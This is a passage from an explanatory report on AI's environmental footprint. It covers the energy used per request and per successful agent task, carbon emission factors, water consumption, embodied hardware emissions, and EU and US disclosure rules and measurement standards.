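An agent's commands and tests run on CPUs, often in a different building from the model. They may run on the user's laptop or in a rented container, an isolated environment on a cloud server. *Toward Sustainable Agentic AI* (2026) is typical in counting only the model's energy. Its estimates for coding agents leave out the energy used to start the container, install the code, and run the tools and tests.

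Raj, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution*, measured both sides on a single machine, a GH200 with a 72-core CPU and one GPU. The table gives the CPU's share of dynamic energy, which excludes what the chips draw when idle:

| Work | CPU share of dynamic energy |
|---|---|
| Programming, up to 8 tasks at once | 10–16% |
| Programming, 128 tasks at once | 33% |
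| Web pages summarised on the CPU | 42–57% |
| Searching a large document collection | 61% |

Idle power was almost equal, at 140 watts for the CPU and 142 for the GPU, so including it would bring every share closer to half. The team calculated the CPU's power by subtracting the GPU reading from the reading for the whole module. If they used the GH200's "instant" reading for the GPU, which includes the CPU, their figure for the CPU's share would be too small.

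These results seem to conflict with those of Luo and colleagues, who found that their server's CPUs drew no more power while an agent ran its commands than during ordinary chat. The difference is probably due to the number of tasks, since running 128 sets of tests on 72 cores keeps a CPU far busier than running a few.

The time each part of an agent's task takes is a poor substitute for an energy measurement. In tests by Choi and colleagues, local commands took 39% of the time in programming tasks, but the CPU's share of the energy could be much smaller because a container uses little CPU power while it waits for the model. While an agent runs its tests, a GPU in a shared service can answer other people's requests, but a GPU that serves a single user sits idle and still draws static power.

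The size of the machine also affects how much of the energy goes to the GPUs. Astekin, Tun and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Sustainable Agents*, ran small open models on three machines and recorded the energy with CodeCarbon. GPUs used 97% of the energy on a server with eight H100s. CPU and memory together used 52% on a server with two workstation GPUs and 42% on a desktop with one. These last two shares are uncertain because CodeCarbon normally estimates memory power from a rule of thumb.

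For someone using a commercial agent from a laptop, the missing energy is probably small. Hausfather estimates that his laptop draws about 50 watts, or 0.4 kWh over an eight-hour day, compared with 3 kWh a day in the data centre, and the laptop would have been on anyway. The missing energy could matter much more for a company that runs thousands of test suites in the cloud.

### Images and video

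Most image and video generators are diffusion models. They start with random noise and remove a little of it at each step until a picture remains. Every step is a full pass through the model over the whole picture, so

energy per image ≈ number of steps × energy per step

An image model that uses less energy per step can still use more per image if it takes more steps. Chung and colleagues found that Hunyuan-DiT 1.2, which has 1.5 billion weights and takes 50 steps, used more energy per image than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, which has 8.1 billion weights and takes 28 steps. Across all the image models they tested, which had between 0.6 and 12 billion weights, the energy per image varied by a factor of 20.

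Generating a video takes roughly 10 to 100 times as much energy as generating an image. On B200 GPUs, one video used between 26 kilojoules (7 Wh) and 1.16 megajoules (322 Wh) of GPU energy. Resolution and the number of frames explain much of this range. CogVideoX 1.5, with 5 billion weights, used more energy than Wan 2.1, with 14 billion, largely because its frames have 2.6 times as many pixels. HunyuanVideo, which makes 129 frames at 1,280 × 720 pixels, used the most energy, four times as much as Wan 2.1, though the two models are about the same size.

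The 322 Wh for one HunyuanVideo clip equals the GPU energy of about 6,300 average chat replies. Multiplying by the usual factor of 1.7 to 2 to include the rest of the server and the building gives 550 to 640 Wh, about as much as Hausfather's median coding session.

Chung and colleagues ran every model with its default settings. Users can often choose fewer steps, a lower resolution or a shorter clip. Halving the steps roughly halves the energy, with some loss of quality. Newer chips have reduced energy use much less for video than for text. At matched time limits, the B200's median energy saving over the H100 was 4% for video, compared with 35% for language models.

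### Energy per request or per completed task

Generating a video takes one request, while a coding agent splits a task into dozens of requests, and the number isn't fixed in advance. Halving the energy per request therefore saves nothing if the agent then needs twice as many requests to finish the task.

Panigrahy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *Energy per Successful Goal*, propose measuring the energy of the whole task, including failed attempts:

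energy per successful task = total energy of all tasks ÷ number of successful tasks

In one of the team's examples, Mistral 7B, a model with 7 billion weights, failed twice at a logic question and finished on the third attempt. The task used 487 joules over 21 requests, an average of 23 joules per request, which would have been much the same without the failures. When the team forced attempts at reasoning questions to fail, each failure added about as much energy as a complete successful attempt, while energy per request changed by less than 15%.

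Energy per finished task can be misleading, because an agent can finish with a wrong answer. In a test that required several tool calls, IBM's Granite 8B finished every task and solved none. It used 1,860 joules per finished task, less energy than two of the three models that solved any tasks. Ranking models by energy per successful task instead of per attempted task changed which model came first in 6 of 14 comparisons.

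When an agent fails often, its failed attempts can account for most of the energy used per solved task. In *AgentStop* (2026), a study of agents on consumer devices, a 30-billion-weight Qwen model solved 18.8% of a standard set of programming tasks and used about 3 Wh on each task it failed. It failed 4.3 tasks for every one it solved, so the failures added about 13 Wh per solved task to the energy of the successful attempt.

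Energy per successful task can also show whether a task needs an agent at all. On one school mathematics problem, a single request to Qwen3 30B used 142 joules. An agent built on the same model planned, solved the problem twice and wrote a final answer, using 853 joules, and both were right. Panigrahy and colleagues derive a simple rule for such cases. The agent uses less energy per success only if

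agent's success rate > energy ratio × single request's success rate

An agent that uses six times the energy of a single request therefore uses less energy per success only if the single request succeeds less than a sixth of the time. In all 41 comparisons where both methods succeeded reasonably often, the agent used 1.8 to 51 times as much energy per success. On an exact calculation that Mistral 7B got right in only 3 of 30 attempts, the agent passed the sum to a calculator and used a twenty-fifth as much energy per correct answer as single requests did.

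Astekin and colleagues reached a similar result with programming tasks. A team of four agents used 6.36 times as much energy on average as a single request. It scored higher only at finding security flaws, and that difference was not statistically significant. Both studies used mostly small models, and the agents in Panigrahy and colleagues' tests never checked their own answers. The extra energy may be worthwhile more often for large commercial agents that run tests and repair their code, since many of their tasks are impossible in a single request.

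Energy per request is still worth reporting, because to calculate energy per successful task, someone has to judge whether each task succeeded. Tests can settle that for code, but for open-ended writing, Panigrahy and colleagues could check only features such as length and required words. That measure is also undefined if no task succeeds.

The energy a task uses also depends heavily on when in a session the agent does it. In the engineer's Claude Code record, the kind of task explained only 6% of the variation in tokens per task. The number of requests, the position in the session and the model together explained 89%. A small correction late in a long session can take more energy than a larger job in a new one, so an average per task means little unless everyone runs the same tasks from the same starting point.

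Providers can measure the energy of each request but often cannot tell where a task begins or whether it succeeded, while users know both but cannot measure the energy. Energy per successful task is the better measure for choosing between models or agents on a fixed set of tasks, but energy per request is the measure a provider can report for its whole service. If providers published separate energy figures for new input, cached input and output tokens at stated context lengths, users could add up the energy of their own tasks.

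## From electricity to carbon, water and hardware manufacturing

The environmental harm from a watt-hour depends on how the power station generated it, how the data centre cools its machines and how much hardware the service needs. Google's median Gemini text prompt, which uses 0.24 Wh, is a useful example because Elsworth and colleagues also published its carbon and water figures.

### Carbon from electricity

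Converting electricity into emissions takes one multiplication:

emissions = energy × emission factor

The emission factor is the amount of greenhouse gas that power stations release for each kilowatt-hour. The usual unit is grams of CO₂-equivalent (CO₂e), which expresses methane and other gases as the amount of CO₂ that would cause the same warming. Google's factor for 2024 was 94 grams per kilowatt-hour after crediting the clean power it had bought. The prompt's 0.24 Wh is 0.00024 kWh, so it emits

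0.00024 × 94 = 0.023 grams

Other factors give very different results for the same prompt. Sustainable AI Group's CLEER dashboard assumes by default that data centres run on their own gas generators. Two of the 2023 factors below come from *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* (Schneider, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a study of Google's TPU chips. The Swiss factor comes from *Green500* (Richart, Paolini and colleagues, 2026), which measured a cluster of H100 GPUs at EPFL, a university in Lausanne.

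| Electricity | Grams per kWh | Emissions of a 0.24 Wh prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss average, 2025 | 57 | 0.014 g |
| Google, market-based, 2024 | 94 | 0.023 g |
| Google, market-based, 2023 | 135 | 0.032 g |
| Google, clean power matched hour by hour, 2023 | 212 | 0.051 g |
| Google, location-based, 2024 | 345 | 0.083 g |
| Gas generators on site | 640 | 0.15 g |

The highest carbon result is 11 times the lowest, whereas Google's widest and narrowest measurements of the prompt's energy, 0.24 and 0.10 Wh, differ by a factor of only 2.4. When two published carbon figures disagree, the emission factor is therefore a good thing to check first. CLEER's default PUE of 1.45 would also raise the prompt's energy to 0.32 Wh and its emissions on gas power to 0.20 grams.

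### Average, market-based and marginal factors

A location-based emission factor is the average carbon intensity of the grids that supply the data centres. Schneider and colleagues consider it essential for comparing machines, because clean-power purchases vary between companies and over time and can hide differences in the hardware.

A market-based factor gives a company credit for the clean power it buys. In 2024 Google's purchases took 251 grams off its location-based factor of 345. The argument for this method is that it rewards companies for paying for wind and solar farms, but the rules about which purchases qualify are loose. Under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the main international standard for corporate emissions, a company can match its electricity use over a whole year with certificates from anywhere in a broad market. The United States and Canada count as one market, although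 they have many separate grids.

Suppose a data centre uses 100 kWh by day and 100 kWh at night, on a grid that emits 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, and its owner buys certificates for 200 kWh of solar power. Annual matching brings its calculated emissions to zero. Hourly matching leaves the night's 100 kWh uncovered, so its calculated emissions are 40 kilograms. For Google in 2023, hourly matching on each local grid raises the emission factor from 135 to 212 grams per kilowatt-hour. Schneider and colleagues cite energy models in which this stricter matching cuts grid emissions more than annual matching. Google has started buying certificates that record the hour of generation, according to S&P Global.

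Two companies can also claim the same clean power. When one buys a wind farm's certificates, other companies on the grid should calculate their emissions from the remaining electricity, the residual mix. Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants' Review Report* on the 2025 figures of Alphabet, Google's parent company, includes a note that comprehensive residual factors exist only for Europe, so double counting is possible elsewhere. According to the same report, clean-energy purchases cut Alphabet's emissions from bought energy by 93% in North America but by only 16% in the Asia-Pacific region. A fleet-wide factor of 94 grams is therefore a poor guide to the emissions from a prompt processed in an Asian data centre.

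Purchases also account for part of the improvement that Google reports. Elsworth and colleagues found that total emissions per median prompt fell 44-fold between May 2024 and May 2025. Emissions from electricity alone fell 47-fold, because energy use fell 33-fold and the market-based factor fell from 135 to 94 grams. The location-based factor fell only from 366 to 345 grams, so by that method electricity emissions would have fallen about 35-fold. The two methods diverged further in 2025, when Google's operational emissions fell by 2% while its electricity use rose by 37%, according to ESG Today's *Google Cuts Operational Emissions, But Says Moonshot Climate Goals "Getting Harder"*.

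Neither method estimates how much emissions would change if people sent fewer prompts. That requires a marginal factor, which is the emissions per kilowatt-hour of the power stations that would run less. For example, if a grid gets half its electricity from nuclear power and half from gas plants emitting 450 grams per kilowatt-hour, its average factor is 225 grams, ignoring the small emissions from nuclear power. But if the nuclear plants always run at full output, only the gas plants adjust to changes in demand, so the marginal factor is 450 grams. Emissions from the 0.24 Wh prompt are 0.05 grams using the average factor and 0.11 grams using the marginal factor.

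Marginal factors are harder to establish because nobody can observe which plant would have run otherwise, and a lasting rise in demand also changes which plants companies build. They also cannot be used to divide a grid's total emissions among its users. If every customer in the example applied 450 grams, their emissions would add up to twice what the grid emits.

In *More than Carbon*, a life-cycle study of Nvidia's A100 GPU, Falk, Ekchajzer and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction for whole products. An attributional assessment describes the impacts of what exists, while a consequential one estimates the effects of a change in demand. They chose the first to describe the current impact of training models, not the market's response to more training. Average factors suit that purpose and a company's annual accounts, but someone deciding whether to build a new data centre needs the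 marginal effect. If the developer installs gas generators to power the site, a factor near 640 grams applies however clean the surrounding grid is, because the extra electricity comes from those generators.

### Water

Evaporating water carries away heat with little electricity, so many data centres cool their machines that way. Engineers measure the water with water usage effectiveness (WUE), the litres used for each kilowatt-hour that the computing equipment uses. Google's was 1.15 in 2024. Because the ratio refers only to computing equipment, Elsworth and colleagues first subtract the energy for cooling and power conversion:

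(0.24 − 0.02) Wh × 1.15 L/kWh = 0.25 mL

They report 0.26 mL, or about five drops, and rounding explains the difference.

That figure is for consumption, meaning water that does not return to its source, mostly because it evaporates. Withdrawal is all the water a site takes in. Google consumes about 80% of what it withdraws, so the prompt's withdrawal would be about 0.32 mL. The gap can be much larger with other cooling systems. The EPFL cluster uses water pumped from Lake Geneva for cooling in summer, and a system that returns such water to the lake slightly warmer withdraws a lot but consumes almost none.

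Power stations also consume water, mainly to cool their steam. *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* (2025), by Li, Yang and colleagues, includes it, and *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) follows the same method:

water = energy × (on-site factor + off-site factor)

As an illustration, if power stations consume 3 litres of water per kilowatt-hour, generating the prompt's 0.24 Wh of electricity, including the part used for cooling, adds 0.24 × 3 = 0.72 mL. The total is then about 1 mL, about four times Google's figure.

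Li and colleagues' estimate is far higher still, at roughly 10 to 50 mL for a medium-length reply from GPT-3 in Microsoft's American data centres. With the factors above, that much water would correspond to 2.4 to 12 Wh per reply, so most of the remaining gap probably comes from the energy assumed for each reply. GPT-3 dates from 2020 and is about the same size as BLOOM, which used 4 Wh per request without batching.

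The harm from water use depends on location as well as volume, because a litre matters much more where towns and farms already compete for water. Google says new data centres in areas of high water stress will use air cooling in normal operation, so the same prompt may consume almost no on-site water in one place and well over 0.26 mL in another.

Air cooling usually takes more electricity. If it raised the PUE from 1.09 to 1.2, the prompt would use another 0.024 Wh. Air cooling would save 0.25 mL of water at the data centre, but generating the extra electricity would use 0.07 mL at power stations and emit 0.008 grams of CO₂e at Google's location-based factor. This is worthwhile in a dry region, especially if the power stations are somewhere wetter.

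### Estimating the emissions from making hardware

Embodied emissions come from mining raw materials, making chips, assembling and transporting machines, and constructing buildings. No sensor measures them, so researchers add up estimates for the parts. For a processor, *Unveiling Environmental Impacts of Large Language Model Serving* (2025) uses a modelling tool called ACT, whose formula is

emissions = die area × (electricity + gases + raw materials) ÷ yield

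The die is the chip's piece of silicon, and the terms in brackets are emissions per square centimetre. Yield, which the paper sets at 87.5%, is the share of chips that work. Dividing by the yield spreads the emissions of the failed chips over the working ones. Packaging adds an amount for each chip. For DRAM, the paper uses a flat rate of 65 grams per gigabyte.

HBM, the GPU's own memory, has a much larger footprint. Nvidia's *Product Carbon Footprint (PCF) Summary for HGX H100* attributes 546 kilograms to the memory on a board of eight H100 GPUs, or about 850 grams for each of its 640 gigabytes. HBM consists of stacked memory chips, and a fault in one can spoil the others. *Embodied Emissions of 2.5D and 3D Scaling in Chipletized GPUs* (2026) assumes that 99% of attachments succeed and that a failure wastes everything in the package. With 20 attachments, only 82% of packages would work,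 which would raise the emissions per working package by 22%. The model leaves out the thinning of the memory chips before stacking.

The whole H100 board has a footprint of 1,312 kilograms of CO2 equivalent. Memory accounts for 42% of it, the GPUs and other chips for 25% and cooling parts for 18%. For the equivalent board of eight B200s, Nvidia reports 2,274 kilograms, with memory accounting for 49%. Both figures exclude the host server.

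Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2026), in *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production*, estimate a card's footprint from its die area and memory size, plus a fixed 33 kilograms for everything else. They get 225 kilograms for one H100, 78% of it from memory, against Nvidia's 164. Part of the gap comes from memory size. At their rate of 1.84 kilograms per gigabyte, their 176 kilograms of memory implies a card with 96 gigabytes, while the H100s on Nvidia's board have 80. With 80 gigabytes, their total would be 197 kilograms. The rest of the memory gap comes from the rate, which assumes older, less dense memory chips. Their rate for the GPU die is also based on an older manufacturing process but is probably too low, so the two errors partly cancel.

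A server's host components can have more embodied carbon than its GPUs. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) puts a French supercomputer's four-GPU server at 2,056 kilograms, including 1,400 for the host. *EcoServe* (2025) finds that hosts account for over half the embodied carbon of the AI systems that cloud companies rent out, largely because of memory, storage and the main circuit board. It estimates 110 grams per gigabyte of flash storage. At that rate, 30 terabytes would add 3,300 kilograms, two and a half times as much as Nvidia's board of eight H100s.

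Schneider and colleagues attribute about 38% of the manufacturing emissions of Google's chips to HBM and DRAM together. The TPU v6e's manufacturing footprint is nearly double the v5e's, mainly because its host has three times as much DRAM.

Published footprints for one accelerator therefore depend heavily on what they include. In the table, *Measured from the feed* (2026), a study of AI video generation, adds an eighth of a host server to each GPU. Richart and colleagues divide their whole cluster's 387 tonnes by its 320 GPUs.

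| Source | Accelerator | Included besides the accelerator | kg CO₂e per accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | H100 | Share of the GPU board | 164 |
| Morand and colleagues | H100 | Nothing | 225 |
| *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* | H100 | Share of the host | 514 |
| *Measured from the feed* | H100 | Share of the host | 886 |
| Richart and colleagues | H100 | Host, network, storage, administration servers and spare parts | 1,210 |
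| Nvidia | B200 | Share of the GPU board | 284 |
| Schneider and colleagues | TPU v6e | Share of the host and building | 692 |
| Schneider and colleagues | TPU v5p | Share of the host and building | 1,101 |

### From a machine to a prompt

Researchers spread embodied emissions over the hours of useful work that the hardware does. Falk and colleagues write this as

emissions per active hour = embodied emissions ÷ (lifetime in hours × utilisation)

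Utilisation here is the share of its life that the GPU spends on useful work. Richart and colleagues assume six years of constant use and get 23 grams per GPU-hour. If the GPUs were busy only half the time, the result would be 46 grams. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* uses 13 grams, based on a four-year life. The French supercomputer study assumes its servers last ten years, which gives about 6 grams. The three studies' figures are all for clusters of H100s, and they differ by about a factor of four.

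For the Gemini prompt, Elsworth and colleagues add 0.010 grams for embodied emissions and small direct emissions from sources such as backup generators and refrigerant leaks. This figure uses results from Schneider and colleagues, which also allow a rough check. Over six years, a TPU v6e uses about 15,700 kWh, including its share of host and cooling energy, and its embodied emissions are 692 kilograms. That is 44 grams per kilowatt-hour, or 0.011 grams for a 0.24 Wh prompt. The same calculation for the TPU v5p gives 0.008 grams, so Google's figure is consistent with its own hardware data.

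Adding the 0.023 grams from electricity gives 0.033 grams, which Google rounds to 0.03. Hardware and direct emissions make up 30% of this total. They would make up 11% with the location-based factor and 6% with on-site gas generators.

The emission factor of electricity can change which GPU power limit produces the lowest emissions. A lower limit saves electricity but slows the GPU, so each calculation accounts for more of the emissions from making the hardware. When Richart and colleagues ran a standard supercomputing test on their cluster, a limit of 450 watts per GPU used the least energy, but 500 watts caused the lowest emissions. Hardware accounted for about a third of the total because Switzerland's electricity is low-carbon. With an emission factor of 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, hardware's share would fall to about 6%, and the best limit for carbon would be much closer to the best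 one for energy. During decode, a GPU often draws too little power for such limits to have any effect.

Manufacturing causes a much larger share of other kinds of environmental damage than of climate impact. Falk and colleagues took an A100 apart and analysed its materials. Over a three-year life on French electricity, use caused 87% of the card's climate impact, but manufacturing caused at least 85% of the depletion of minerals and metals. Most of that depletion came from the copper in the heat sink, so cleaner electricity would do little to reduce it.

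### Mistral's life-cycle study

According to Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025), a 400-token Le Chat reply causes 1.14 grams of CO₂e, consumes 45 mL of water and depletes mineral resources by the equivalent of 0.16 milligrams of antimony, the scarce metal that such studies use as a yardstick. By Mistral's conversion rates, that equals about 0.07 milligrams of gold. The consultancy Carbone 4 and ADEME, the French environment agency, worked on the study, and two other consultancies reviewed it. Mistral calls these impacts "marginal", apparently meaning only that they exclude model training.

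Mistral's carbon figure is about 35 times Google's. Mistral used location-based emission factors, and using them for Google too raises its figure from 0.033 to 0.093 grams per prompt, which cuts the ratio to 12.

Manufacturing is unlikely to explain the rest. Google's figure includes it too, although Mistral had to approximate the footprint of its GPUs. TechSpot's *How much pollution does AI create?* reports that training and inference caused 85.5% of Mistral Large 2's lifetime emissions. If the same share applies to a single reply, running the model caused about 0.97 grams of its emissions, which corresponds to 2.8 Wh at Google's location-based factor. Carbone 4 calls the hardware share "significant", so manufacturing may account for more than this assumes. But even if manufacturing caused half the reply's emissions and gas generators supplied all the electricity, the reply would have used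 0.9 Wh, nearly four times as much as Google's prompt.

The most likely cause of the difference between Mistral's and Google's figures is model size. Mistral measured replies of a fixed length from a large model, and found that impacts are roughly proportional to model size. Google's median prompt may have gone to a small model and had a shorter reply. Le Chat also has fewer users than Gemini, so its servers may process fewer prompts per batch.

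The gap in water use is wider, about 170-fold. Google counts only the water that cools its data centres, while Mistral's life-cycle analysis should also cover the water consumed by power stations and chip factories. Still, at the 4.15 litres per kilowatt-hour assumed above, Mistral's 45 mL corresponds to 11 Wh, far more electricity than one would infer from the carbon figure.

Mistral's total for training the model and running it for 18 months is 20,400 tonnes of CO₂e and 281,000 cubic metres of water, or 14 mL of water per gram of CO₂e. A single reply consumes 39 mL per gram. Le Chat may therefore run on electricity that emits less carbon but uses more water than the electricity used for training, as nuclear power can. In that case, a reply would use more energy than the 2.8 Wh estimated from Google's emission factor. Mistral has not published its emission factor, so the energy could be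 anywhere from about 1 Wh to more than 10 Wh.

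## Reporting rules and measurement standards

No law specified what Mistral had to include in its study of Le Chat. The European Union now requires AI companies to document their models' energy use and large data centres to report their own, but neither rule provides the public with a figure for the energy used per request.

### The AI Act and inference

The EU's 2024 AI Act sets rules for providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and which power chatbots. Article 53 requires these providers to keep technical documentation and give it on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. The European Parliament and Council's *Annex XI* (2024) lists what the documentation must contain, including the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model". A provider that doesn't know the figure may estimate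 it from the computing resources used.

The duty took effect in August 2025, and models already on sale then have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Green Software Foundation's *Software Carbon Intensity for AI and EU AI Act Environmental Compliance* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Open-source models are largely exempt unless they are classed as a "systemic risk", which depends mainly on how much computing was used to train them.

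The wording leaves it unclear whether the energy used to answer requests counts. *AI, Climate, and Regulation* (2024), a legal analysis, treated inference as a gap in the law and proposed an interpretation that would cover it. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can sign to show how they comply, includes a documentation form with a footnote that counts inference as part of a model's energy consumption. However, companies only have to enter the computation used for inference on the form, not the energy, because the energy depends on more than the model.

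For training, signatories report the energy used in megawatt-hours and describe how they measured or estimated it, or write "N/A" if a cloud or chip supplier withheld critical information. For inference, they report the number of arithmetic operations in a task of their choice, such as generating 100,000 tokens, and name the hardware. The form has no field for inference energy, although the Green Software Foundation describes the code as requiring signatories to report it.

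The number of operations is a poor substitute for energy measured in joules. In Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4o, halving the GPU's assumed speed doubles the energy but would leave the operation count on the form unchanged. The count also wouldn't reflect the 36-fold energy reduction that Caravaca and colleagues got from batching, since a batched request needs about as much arithmetic as one served alone.

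The form also does not specify what the training figure must cover. The Act lets the Commission set a measurement method in a further regulation, and until it does, each provider describes its own. One provider could count only the energy used by GPUs and another that of the whole data centre, so their figures for the same training run might differ by a factor of 1.7 to 2 even if both measured correctly.

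The Commission has since funded a study of how to measure AI's energy use in both training and inference. According to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*, it has also consulted companies on this, and their answers will help design a possible energy and emissions label for AI. The Act also calls for technical standards on energy use, and the Commission must report on their progress by August 2028.

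The Digital Omnibus, the 2026 package of amendments to the Act, seems not to have changed the energy duty. The European Commission's original proposal, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), would have changed or added 28 articles but left Article 53 and Annex XI as they were. The changes listed in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, concern new prohibitions, the marking of AI-generated content and later deadlines for high-risk systems.

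### What data centres report

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires energy reporting by data centre rather than by model. It covers data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment, a threshold that about 50 servers with eight H100s each would reach. By 15 May each year, operators send the previous year's figures to a European database. They measure total energy where the supply enters the site, and computing energy at the backup power units that feed the servers.

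These figures are meter readings, and they include the CPUs and DRAM that GPU-only figures leave out. But they combine the energy use of CPUs, DRAM, GPUs, disks and network equipment, and they don't separate a chatbot's energy use from a payroll system's. In a colocation centre, where customers install their own machines, the operator may not know which machines run AI.

The public sees only national and EU totals because the regulation requires the Commission and member states to keep each site's data confidential. Schmidt and Joyner (2026) report in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* that Microsoft and the lobby group DigitalEurope proposed identical wording for this clause in early 2024, and that the final text adopted it almost word for word. The Commission replied that confidentiality had always been part of its plan. Ten legal scholars told the reporters that the clause could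 breach EU transparency rules, and some members of the European Parliament have since demanded its removal, according to Investigate Europe's *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*.

People close to the Commission told Schmidt and Joyner that data centres' figures are kept secret because operators might otherwise stop reporting. Yet only 36% of eligible data centres, about 770, had reported, and the Commission considered 80% of the data reliable. Usable data may therefore cover less than a third of eligible sites.

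Some of this will become public under a rating scheme that the Commission adopted on 21 September 2026. Parliament and the member states then had two months to examine it before it could take effect, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026). Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* reports that each data centre would get a public label graded from A to G for its PUE and water use, with the first labels due by 15 August 2027.

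A grade based on PUE doesn't measure how efficiently the computers work. Uptime Intelligence's *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026) criticised this omission. PUE can even worsen when a site uses less energy to do the same work. Suppose a site uses 100 units of energy for computing and 20 for cooling and power conversion, a PUE of 1.2. New GPUs then do the same work with 35 fewer units. If half of the overhead is fixed and the rest falls in proportion to computing energy, the overhead falls only to 16.5 units. Total energy drops from 120 to 81.5 units, but PUE rises to 1.25.

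The industry has a different complaint, summed up in the title of a technology trade association's statement, *EU's First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities* (Peters, 2026). The point about geography is fair, since a site in Seville needs more cooling than one in Helsinki. The Commission is also preparing minimum performance standards. Its consultation closes on 14 December 2026, and a proposal should follow in the second quarter of 2027, according to ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026).

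### The United States

American lawmakers have sought less detail about models. The Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act of 2024, a Senate bill, would have ordered a federal study and set up a voluntary reporting system, but it lapsed when that Congress ended. California's SB 253, a 2023 law, requires companies that do business in the state and have annual revenue above $1 billion to report their greenhouse gas emissions. These are company-wide totals, so Google's would combine Gemini with search, YouTube and its offices.

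### Voluntary tests and standards

MLPerf Power comes closest to a laboratory standard. MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs the MLPerf speed tests, and the power version adds an external meter that measures the power the machine draws from its supply. The rules fix the model, the data and the required accuracy, and one version of the test also limits how long users wait. Dividing the measured watts by tokens per second gives joules per token for the whole server. Participants choose which machines to enter and tune them carefully, so the results reflect busy, well-run servers and are of little use for estimating energy use under ordinary traffic.

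The AI Energy Score tests every model on the same GPU, with the same prompts and a batch size of one. Its star ratings help people choose between two open models to run on their own machines, but can't be used to calculate the energy consumed by a given number of requests.

The Green Software Foundation's specification, Software Carbon Intensity for AI, measures emissions instead of energy:

SCI = (E × I + M) ÷ R

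E is the energy used, I the local grid's emissions per kilowatt-hour, M a share of the emissions from making the hardware, and R the unit of work. The hardware share is

M = total embodied emissions × (time reserved ÷ lifespan) × (resources reserved ÷ total resources)

Suppose a company reserves two of a server's eight GPUs for an hour. The server draws 7 kilowatts, its manufacture emitted 4,000 kilograms of CO₂e, and it will last five years. The company's quarter of the electricity is 1.75 kWh, which produces 604 grams of CO₂e at Google's location-based factor of 345 grams per kWh. Its quarter of the manufacturing emissions for that hour is 23 grams. If the company generates 4 million tokens in that hour, the score is 0.00016 grams per token. The electricity (E) and manufacturing (M) terms both cover everything the company reserved, so idle time raises the score.

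The specification excludes carbon offsets and uses local grid factors, so Google could not use its market-based figure of 94 grams. It still leaves several choices open, and the Foundation acknowledges that average and marginal grid factors can give very different results, that manufacturers seldom publish data on embodied emissions, and that nobody has to verify a score.

The specification's unit for language models is one token "processed", which apparently includes input. Most of what a coding agent processes is cached text, so an agent that rereads more of it could score better while using more electricity. For agents, the specification uses a whole workflow as the unit, which avoids this problem as long as people agree on what a workflow is.

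The base specification is an international standard, ISO/IEC 21031:2024, but the AI extension is newer and still changing. Two other documents are broader and less prescriptive. ISO/IEC TR 20226, a 2025 technical report on AI and sustainability, contains no requirements, and France's AFNOR Spec 2314, from 2024, is voluntary guidance on measuring and reducing AI's environmental impact.

| Instrument | Boundary | Unit | Do CPU and DRAM count? | Who sees the result |
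|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act form, training | Provider's choice | MWh | Provider's choice | Authorities, on request |
| AI Act form, inference | Arithmetic only | Operations per chosen task | No | Authorities, on request |
| EU data centre reporting | Whole site, and computing equipment separately | kWh a year | Yes, in one total | Authorities; public sees national totals |
| EU data centre label | Whole site | Grade from A to G | Only as part of PUE | Public |
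| MLPerf Power | Whole server or system | Watts at a stated speed | Yes | Public |
| AI Energy Score | GPU | Wh per 1,000 requests, and stars | No | Public |
| Software Carbon Intensity for AI | All hardware reserved | Grams of CO₂e per token, image or workflow | Yes | Up to the company |

### The argument over disclosure

Without official figures, people use whatever is available. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) traces the popular claim that a ChatGPT request uses ten times as much energy as a web search to a remark by Alphabet's chairman about what such a request might cost. Others combined that remark with a figure for the energy used by a search, which Google had published in 2009. The paper also found that in May 2025, 84% of the traffic it examined went to models with no environmental disclosure.

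Careful outside researchers do better, but they have limited knowledge of a provider's setup. In tests by Krupp and colleagues, Mistral's service produced only about a third as many tokens as their own copy of the smaller model on their newest GPUs. They could only suggest differences in setup that might explain the gap, such as hidden instructions that Mistral adds to each request.

*AI, Climate, and Transparency*, a later legal analysis, argues that public figures would let customers compare providers and would make providers compete on energy use. It recommends reporting the cumulative energy use of the servers. This figure would include CPUs and DRAM but exclude cooling, which varies more with the site than with the model.

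The companies' main objection is confidentiality. When the EU code was still a draft, Microsoft's German subsidiary sent the economics ministry in Berlin a paper, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, which Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) dates to 8 April 2025. The subsidiary unsuccessfully asked for the inference item to be removed, arguing that the Act covers only computing used in development and that the form risked exposing trade secrets without clear regulatory value.

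The worry about trade secrets makes some sense for the operation count, because dividing the operations per token by two gives roughly the number of weights the model uses for each token, which OpenAI, for one, has never published for GPT-4o. An energy figure reveals much less, because it also depends on the chips, batch size and reply length. By asking for operations instead of joules, the code collects a more sensitive and less useful number, although only the authorities see it. Google and Mistral have published footprints for their chatbots, which also suggests that an average per request isn't very sensitive.

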